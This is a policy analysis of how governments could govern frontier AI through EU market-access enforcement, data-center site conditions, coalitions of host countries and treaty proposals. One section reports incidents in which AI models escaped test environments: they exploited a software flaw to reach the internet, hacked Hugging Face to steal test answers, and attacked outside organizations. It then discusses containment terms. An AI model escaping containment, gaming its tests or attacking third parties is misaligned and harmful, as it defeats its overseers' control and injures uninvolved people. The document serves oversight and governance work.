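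Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty to protect infrastructure means a market access rule can set a security standard for a data center in Indiana, although European officials would find it hard to inspect the site's physical security.

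The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has several tools:

- Information requests. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined merely for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.
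- Evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, and can make the developer turn off logs that would record what they did.
- Restrictions. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, limit a model's availability or withdraw it.
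- Interim orders. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act.
- Fines. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

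This is much deeper access than a host would get under the draft terms, which leave the weights with the developer. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could also be fined $600 million, which would be enough to deter it from skipping the test in the earlier example even if the Commission had only a one in ten chance of finding out.

However, the Act doesn't require an official test before each release. Developers evaluate their own models, and the Commission steps in when it has a reason. The Commission is also short of staff for this work. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Commission could now demand that access, but it would still need experts to use it.

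Market access rules can provoke Washington too. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different digital law in July, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

### Have developers left Europe?

Most of the large developers signed the Code of Practice. The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

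A developer that refuses the Code must still comply with the law. According to the Commission's FAQ, it can do so by other means but has to show that they are adequate. Meta still brought its Muse personal agent to the EU in December 2026, after Canada and the United States, according to Vegvari's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (2026).

Companies more often respond by delaying releases than by leaving the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to release in the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

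GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially rules on using personal data for training. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models, so they don't show how a developer would respond to a compulsory evaluation.

The delays were also becoming rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market. Europeans had to wait for the highest-ranked model only once, in 2024, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Developers could use it through the API from the start. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation, because US export controls led Anthropic to pull two of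 its models.

Downloadable models are harder for a market regulator to control. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open while keeping its stronger Muse Wonder closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Act's open-source exemption rewards this split. The exemption covers some paperwork and doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. But if the Commission found a danger after release and ordered a recall, it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. A site condition could stop large data centers from running those copies, but not smaller servers.

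### Can smaller markets do the same?

The UK government's amendment to its cyber bill, tabled on 19 October, appears to use an unusual trigger. As Smith reads it, the law would cover a developer when an essential service relied on its model. Smith thinks this could happen even if the service used a product built on a downloadable model, whose developer might have no British customers. The law might not cover the developer of a chatbot that millions of people used at home if no essential service relied on it.

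The government's stated aim of preventing repeat cyber incidents is narrower. Telecompaper expects secondary legislation, which will probably determine how much testing ministers can require.

Britain would also need a way to put pressure on a developer with no British office or data center, and it could do so through the developer's customers. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes earlier plans to let the government order essential services to stop using technology from companies that threaten national security. Losing the country's power companies and hospitals as customers would matter to a developer. But the plans were aimed at suppliers tied to hostile states, so ministers would struggle to justify using them against an American developer that had only refused a test.

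Smith objects that Britain has no frontier developer of its own and would lose too much by slowing its access to foreign models, and cites GovAI's 7 percent figure as a sign that access is already slowing. The figure is weak evidence against a testing law, because data protection caused most of the delays. GovAI also found that Britain had never had to wait for the highest-ranked model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. If a model was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets some further criteria, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

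South Korean officials can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to fix them, but they have no routine right to test a model before release. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than ten minutes' rent under Microsoft's first Narvik contract. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea has copied the EU's reach over foreign companies but not its penalties, so a developer's main reason to comply is probably to stay on good terms with a country where it wants customers.

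A government can also ask for terms as a buyer. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that ordinary subscriptions and API contracts are too unreliable for something a whole economy may depend on. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with the main developers. These would set the terms for the government's own use and give guarantees to private firms that buy the same models. Leicht distinguishes three risks:

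- The developer raises prices or offers a weaker model. The buyer should make sure it can switch to another supplier.
- Computing runs short and the developer reserves it for other uses. The buyer should have contracts with several providers that run their models in different countries.
- The developer or its government cuts the country off completely. The buyer should keep some secure data centers at home for national security work, and help keep a less advanced developer alive in an allied country as a fallback.

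Leicht is concerned with supply, but a government could add safety terms to such an agreement. It might promise to buy a model for its ministries only after its own institute had tested the model for 20 business days. Unlike a site condition, this promise would cover the model wherever it ran, and nobody would have to renegotiate it when a data center changed tenants. But Leicht expects most countries to need more bargaining power just to get the supply guarantees.

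### The agents that escaped from tests

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can do damage without being on sale. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The Next Web reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organizations.

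*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by July 31. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests to leading developers dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

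On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The companies may have a good defense. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts both incidents out of the Commission's reach, since they happened during tests. There are at least three possible replies:

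- The failure may have been in the company's risk assessment. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This works best if the company already had duties under the Act for the same model.
- The model may already have been on sale. The Next Web calls one of OpenAI's two models, Sol, its flagship. If OpenAI was already offering that version in the EU, its tests didn't come before the model reached the market.
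- The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a working company has certainly reached the real world, but OpenAI could answer that it had planned a closed test and never meant the agent to get out.

The first two replies look stronger than the third, but none would help much with a model that a company never intended to sell and used only for its own research. The Commission's FAQ narrows this gap a little, because it counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance if it's essential to a product the company sells to others. A developer that used an unreleased model to run its European chatbot might therefore be covered. But the guidelines behind the FAQ aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

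### Would a site condition have applied?

Neither Stanciuc nor Constantin says where the computers running the tests were. Most frontier compute is in the United States, so these computers probably were too. If so, no foreign host's condition would have applied.

If OpenAI's test had instead run at the 500 MW site under the draft terms, the incident reporting term would have applied, because it has no research exemption and covers any model at the site that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI couldn't have avoided reporting by arguing that the model was not yet on the market.

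The testing term would have worked less well. Read strictly, it would stop a developer from running its own safety tests at the site until the officials had finished theirs. A sensible host would allow the developer's tests, and these agents escaped during such tests.

The security term probably wouldn't have stopped the escape either, because its measures are designed mainly to prevent theft of the weights. A hacking command can be smaller than a kilobyte, so an agent could send a thousand a second even with outgoing data limited to one megabyte per second.

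A host could close this gap by adding a containment term that requires the developer to move a model to a part of the site with no physical connection to the internet before testing its hacking ability. OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw, but an agent can't use such a flaw to get out if no cable leads outside. An inspector could check the cables without learning anything about the model, so this term suits site approval better than most rules about AI behavior do. It would make some tests less realistic, because the developer would have to use copies of websites. The developer could also run its riskiest tests in Texas, and an agent that escaped there could still attack a company in the host country.

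### Which lever suits which country?

The EU should rely mainly on access to its market. It already has the legal right to test models far more deeply than any host could expect to negotiate, and few developers would give up European customers. Site conditions could add containment rules and reports about internal models, but for now they would reach little of the world's frontier work because Europe hosts so little AI compute.

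A small country with abundant power should do nearly the opposite. Norway's customers are probably worth less to a developer than a 500 MW site, so a Norwegian ban on an untested model would be a weak threat. Norway could use its site approvals to ask for security, incident reports and contained testing. It has less need to bargain for model tests, because it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area, and the Commission's evaluation rules are marked as relevant to that area. Malaysia has no such arrangement, so if it wanted tests, it would have to offer a faster grid connection in return or include them in an agreement to buy AI.

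A country with a useful market and attractive sites could write one testing law that applied to any developer that either sold a frontier model in the country or ran one at a large data center there. Suppose the country accounts for 2 percent of the developer's sales, worth about $3 billion by the earlier calculation, and also has the 500 MW site. If the full package of conditions cost the developer $4 billion, as in the exit example, it would give up either the market or the site alone rather than accept. To escape this law it would have to give up both, at a cost of $5.3 billion, so it would do better to comply.

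## Could allied hosts set common conditions?

Hosts that agree on minimum terms can ask more of a developer than any of them could alone, because the developer can't avoid the terms by moving to another host in the group. No group of hosts has made such an agreement for AI data centers. Governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate, but the United States later won an exemption for its own companies. A similar exemption would weaken an AI agreement even more, because most frontier developers are American.

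### Why hosts undercut one another

Suppose Norway and Finland compete to host a 500 MW site. Each can offer strict terms, meaning the full draft package with testing, or lax terms that don't mention AI. Hosting the site is worth $1 billion to either country in taxes, jobs and other benefits. Each also gains $300 million if the site runs under strict terms in either country, because a stolen or dangerous model could harm both. If their terms match, each has an even chance of getting the site. If their terms differ, the developer picks the country with lax terms.

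The table shows what each country can expect to gain, in millions of dollars, with Norway's gain first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Finland strict | Finland lax |
|---|---|---|
| Norway strict | 800, 800 | 0, 1,000 |
| Norway lax | 1,000, 0 | 500, 500 |

If Finland sets strict terms, Norway gets 800 by matching them and 1,000 by undercutting them. If Finland sets lax terms, Norway gets nothing by being strict and 500 by being lax. Norway therefore does better with lax terms whatever Finland does, and the same is true for Finland. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country ends up with 500, although both would have preferred 800.

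The incentive to undercut grows with the number of hosts. In a group of two, a country will undercut a strict neighbor unless it values strict terms at more than $500 million. In a group of ten, that threshold rises to $900 million, because a country that stays strict has only a one in ten chance of getting the site.

Countries compete for many sites, though, and Norway may hold back from undercutting Finland if it expects Finland to relax its own conditions in return. Undercutting would gain Norway $200 million on the first site and cost it $300 million on every later one. It is not worthwhile if Norway gives each new site at least 40 percent of the weight it gives the one before. But if Norway could undercut secretly on three sites before Finland noticed, that threshold would rise to about 74 percent. A minister who faces an election next year may not give later sites that much weight.

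### What a common floor changes

A common floor is a set of minimum terms that every member agrees to require. Members that undercut it need to face a penalty. If the penalty were $300 million, Norway would get $700 million by undercutting a strict Finland and $800 million by matching it, so it would stay strict. But if Finland had already relaxed its terms, Norway would still do better by doing the same. Members should therefore bring in the terms on the same day.

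The floor also changes the developer's choice. In the earlier exit example, the developer refused one host's terms because it expected them to spread to three other sites, which raised the cost of accepting them to $4 billion, compared with $2.3 billion for leaving. If all four hosts have already adopted the same terms, avoiding them means leaving four sites, at a cost of about $9.2 billion, so the developer would do better to comply. Fear of setting a precedent is a developer's best reason to refuse a single host, but it matters little once the precedent exists.

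This assumes that leaving each site costs as much as before, which may not be true if a large host stays outside the group. If strict terms in both Nordic countries sent the developer to Texas or Abu Dhabi, neither country would gain anything. With the numbers in the table, Norway and Finland would be better off both setting lax terms if the chance of such a move were above 37.5 percent.

Secret side deals could also undermine the floor. A member might keep the strict terms on paper but compensate the developer with cheap land or electricity. Publishing every agreement with a developer would help. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes another safeguard, used in export control, where groups of countries have a "no undercut" policy so that a buyer can't shop around for a willing seller. Under a similar policy for siting compute, if Norway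 turned down a project because the developer refused the floor, Finland would not approve it on weaker terms.

Uneven inspection is harder to fix. Two countries can adopt the same security standard, but one may send inspectors while the other takes the operator's word. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, faces the same problem with banking rules. Trager and colleagues note that it assesses both whether the rules exist and whether national authorities carry them out effectively. A group of hosts would need similar reviews.

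The think tank Chatham House argues that countries pool their power best when they face common threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline. It suggests that a few Nordic countries might coordinate more easily than the whole EU. Norway and Finland also have much to gain from an agreement, since each is the other's closest substitute. But a group that small would leave a developer many other countries to choose from.

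### The global minimum tax

The closest working model for a common minimum standard is the global minimum corporate tax. Countries had competed for decades to attract companies by offering low tax rates. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits wherever they operate.

If one country taxes a company's profits at less than 15 percent, another collects the difference. Suppose a Japanese company makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Japan can collect the missing 10 percent, or $10 million. If Japan doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country then has a reason to charge the full 15 percent itself, because the company will pay the money anyway. This top-up removes most of the gain from undercutting without anyone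 having to punish the low-tax country.

The tax floor lets companies exclude some profit based on their payroll and physical assets in a country. For assets, the rate is falling gradually to 5 percent of their value. At that rate, a company with $10 billion of buildings and chips at a site could exclude $500 million of profit a year. Countries can therefore still use low taxes to compete for AI data centers.

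A top-up tax lets one country, such as Japan, collect tax that another country waived. Hosts could treat model testing the same way. If Malaysia let a developer run an untested model, the EU could test the model before the developer offered it to Europeans, and charge the developer for the work. Malaysia's lax terms would then save the developer little. This method would not work for physical security, because the EU can't supply the guards missing from a site in Johor, Malaysia.

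The American exemption is a warning for any group of hosts. The Biden administration backed the 2021 deal, but Congress never passed the top-up rules, and Trump declared on his first day back in office that the deal had no force in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. The other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt American-owned multinationals, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026 the wider group of more than 140 countries accepted the exemption.

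Other countries can therefore no longer top up an American company's foreign taxes to the 15 percent minimum. A host can still charge that minimum on local profits, but it has less reason to, because no other country will collect the tax if it doesn't. For example, only India could now top up the tax on an American company's data center there, and doing so would cancel much of India's tax holiday.

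If American developers won a similar exemption from common AI conditions, few companies would still be covered. The United States did leave each host's tax on its own territory in place, which is somewhat encouraging because a security standard for a building in Norway is closer to that kind of tax than to a rule that follows American companies around the world.

### How much compute would members host?

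About 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 count. The table divides this share among likely hosts. The EU's part is based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of under 5 percent, and the rest of the split is guesswork.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues base their figures for 2030 on an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts (GW) worldwide. They assume that a quarter of this will be outside the United States and China, as more building moves abroad.

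| Hosts | Share of world AI compute now | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Norway and United Kingdom | 6% | 7 GW |
| Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 4% | 5 GW |
| India, Malaysia and Singapore | 4% | 6 GW |
| Gulf states | 3% | 6 GW |
| Everyone else | 1% | 1 GW |
| Total outside the United States and China | 18% | 25 GW |

A coalition of the hosts in the first two rows would cover a little over half of the compute outside the United States and China now, and a little under half in 2030. Adding India, Malaysia and Singapore would raise its share to about three quarters at both dates. If the share of compute outside the United States and China stayed at 18 percent, the smaller coalition would have about 9 GW in 2030 instead of 12 GW.

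Europe's 7 GW would depend mostly on private companies. The EU plans up to five public "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. By the earlier power calculation, each would need about 240 MW, and all five would need 1.2 GW. The Emirates plan 5 GW on a single campus near Abu Dhabi, which is why the Gulf's share grows so quickly in the table.

Twelve gigawatts would be about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, more than twice Leicht's 5 percent threshold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a bloc with even a single-digit share could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to switch that share off. Setting common minimum conditions requires a less drastic threat, since members would only have to refuse new sites. But the United States would still have most of the compute, so a developer could do without the coalition if it had to.

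### What members could share

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* examines nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international cooperation in overseeing compute providers, evaluating models and monitoring incidents. Those three areas are close to the demands in the draft terms. One reason to cooperate is to limit regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest.

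A group of hosts could share four things:

- One security standard. An operator could design a site once and build it in any member country, and each member would accept the others' assessors. Members could also split the work of writing the standard.
- Test results. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, runs a certification system that bars countries from repeating one another's tests, according to Trager and colleagues. In the exit example, letting a host test models added $100 million to the expected cost of leaks. Four separate hosts would add $400 million, while one test that all four accepted would add $100 million.
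- An incident channel. If someone stole a model's weights at Narvik, a Finnish site running the same model would need to know within hours. Members could forward urgent reports to one another automatically and keep them confidential.
- Inspectors. Suppose ten countries have two large sites each, and a yearly inspection takes five people three weeks. Two shared teams of five could cover all 20 sites. Ten separate teams would need 50 specialists, each with only six weeks of inspections a year.

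Under mutual recognition, developers might all take their models to the most lenient institute. Members could prevent this by assigning the institute themselves and by having institutes review one another's work.

Small countries would benefit most from sharing inspectors. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body monitor companies for any state that asks, while the state keeps the power to punish the companies. They recall that Hans Blix, who once led the UN's nuclear agency, compared his inspectors to elevator inspectors. An elevator inspection would be less convincing if the building's owner had done it.

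The network of AI safety institutes already does some of the groundwork for common conditions. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests to see whether their methods give the same results. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Institutes have to resolve such differences before they can rely on one another's tests.

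That exercise used a model whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need the developer's permission. The network has no power to demand an unreleased model or enter a data center. Norway, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were not among its founders, so some of the hosts that could use its results did not help design its methods.

### What would a host owe under an international agreement?

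Several proposals for governing AI internationally would give duties to the state where the chips are, whoever owns them. The table lists those duties and the consequences for a state that neglected them.

| Proposal | Duty of the state where the chips are | If the state fails |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | License data centers above about 1,000 chips, stop them serving unlicensed developers, and make them account for their chips and report frontier training | Other states can refuse its AI products and withhold chips |
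| Chips for Peace | Hold frontier AI on its territory to common safety standards and monitor large compute providers | Expulsion and loss of access to frontier chips and models |
| Agency modeled on the nuclear agency | Require risk assessments before frontier training, collect reports on how data centers are used, and have them audited | No imports of advanced chips |
| Cap on training compute | Ban training above 10^24 operations, keep all but the smallest clusters in declared sites open to inspection, and update a chip register every 90 days | Sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disable the chips |

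Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which a new international organization would certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation regulators. If a country's aviation oversight falls short, the United States can bar its airlines. States could similarly refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries.

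Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger option, in which a state would have to write this import ban into its own law to be certified. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave it to others. Having the ban in national law would make punishment the default. But this option would probably take more political will to launch, and it could collapse if a few large markets left. With or without this option, the licensing rules would apply far below frontier scale, because 1,000 Blackwell-class chips need only about 2.4 MW.

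In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply to enforce common rules. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer countries, and keep dangerous systems from states outside the agreement. O'Keefe warns that sharing could backfire if a state accepted computing capacity, left the agreement and kept the chips. Data centers would be especially hard to take back from such a state.

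The third proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that an AI agency could grow out of the network of safety institutes. It would begin with model evaluations and later try out data center audits. Only states whose regulations the agency had certified could import advanced chips.

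Trager and colleagues would leave contact with companies mostly to national regulators, partly because an international AI agency's inspectors could pass a developer's secrets to their home governments. States may have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets in the same way. A developer would probably prefer an American official to an international team, but a host that distrusted Washington might not.

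The cap on training compute would demand the most of hosts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. By the earlier calculation, a 100 MW site with Blackwell-class chips could perform 10^24 operations in under seven hours.

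Under the proposed treaty, a host would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. But any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the council that governed the treaty, so Norway would have to enforce the rules on training at Narvik but would have no vote on them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

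Under all four plans, the strongest pressure on a host would come from its need for chips, so American support is close to essential. Norway and Finland could agree on a security standard without it, but they couldn't threaten to cut off anyone's supply of Nvidia chips.

### What have governments agreed so far?

Recent agreements are much weaker than these proposals. On September 21, 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France didn't sign that call, but seven weeks later it gathered governments and companies in Paris for its own declaration, the Paris Call.

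Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to the text on Government.nl. The signatories include Norway, Finland, the UK, France, Canada and Japan, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Malaysia, India and the Emirates are not listed, nor are Google and Meta.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. This could make it easier for hosts to recognize one another's tests. The signatories are more cautious about incidents. They see value in classifying them the same way and sharing information about serious ones, but agree only on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,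 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, though the text doesn't mention where data centers are built or what a host should ask of them. If Norway and Finland adopted the same security standard, they could remind Microsoft and OpenAI of that commitment. A diplomatic statement probably wouldn't help the two countries in court, but it would make it more awkward for the companies to refuse publicly.

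Britain wants to take the subject to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand* for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, so the compact could bring in large hosts that might otherwise undercut a smaller group. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them could weaken the text, and Norway, Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates aren't members. The compact seems more likely to produce shared definitions of incidents than terms for approving data centers.

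Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a compute coalition that would be a loose network of democracies rather than a formal body. They suggest that members recognize one another's safety tests to simplify approvals. They also raise the idea of giving members better access to chips if they keep shared standards, for example on data center security. This would be close to a common site condition, with the United States providing the reward. But they mainly want democracies to build faster, and they warn against regulation that heavily burdens companies abroad. They would probably welcome a single standard in place of ten national ones, but object if it slowed construction.

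### Would host rules help or hinder a treaty?

Host conditions could help prepare for a treaty by training the people who would verify compliance. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and few governments have anyone with that experience. O'Keefe points out that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. A host that already licensed its large sites and kept a list of their chips could meet the 120-day deadline far more easily than one starting from nothing.

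Inspectors who check locks and access logs learn how to prevent theft, but a treaty on training compute would need inspectors who can count chips and tell what they are being used for. Host conditions would build that skill only if they also required companies to declare their chips and training runs and to let inspectors check the declarations.

Strict hosts might instead push compute to laxer places, much as Singapore's pause helped send data centers to Johor. A developer might also split its capacity into smaller sites to stay below a threshold, though this is probably the lesser problem. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy, while clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A developer that built 90 MW sites to avoid a 100 MW threshold would still have about 37,500 Blackwell-class chips at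 each.

A project moving to another country matters more, and the effect depends on which country. If Norway's terms drove a project to Texas, Norway would lose its influence over the site, but the chips would be in a country that any serious treaty would have to include. If the project went to a country that planned to refuse inspectors, a treaty would become harder to enforce.

Security and reporting terms are unlikely to drive much compute elsewhere because they place little burden on developers. They would also give a host its first inspectors and a working channel for reporting incidents. Testing places a greater burden on developers and does less to build a host's ability to inspect. Norway and Finland could therefore begin with one security standard, a shared inspection team and regular declarations of chips and training runs. They could leave model testing to the EU.
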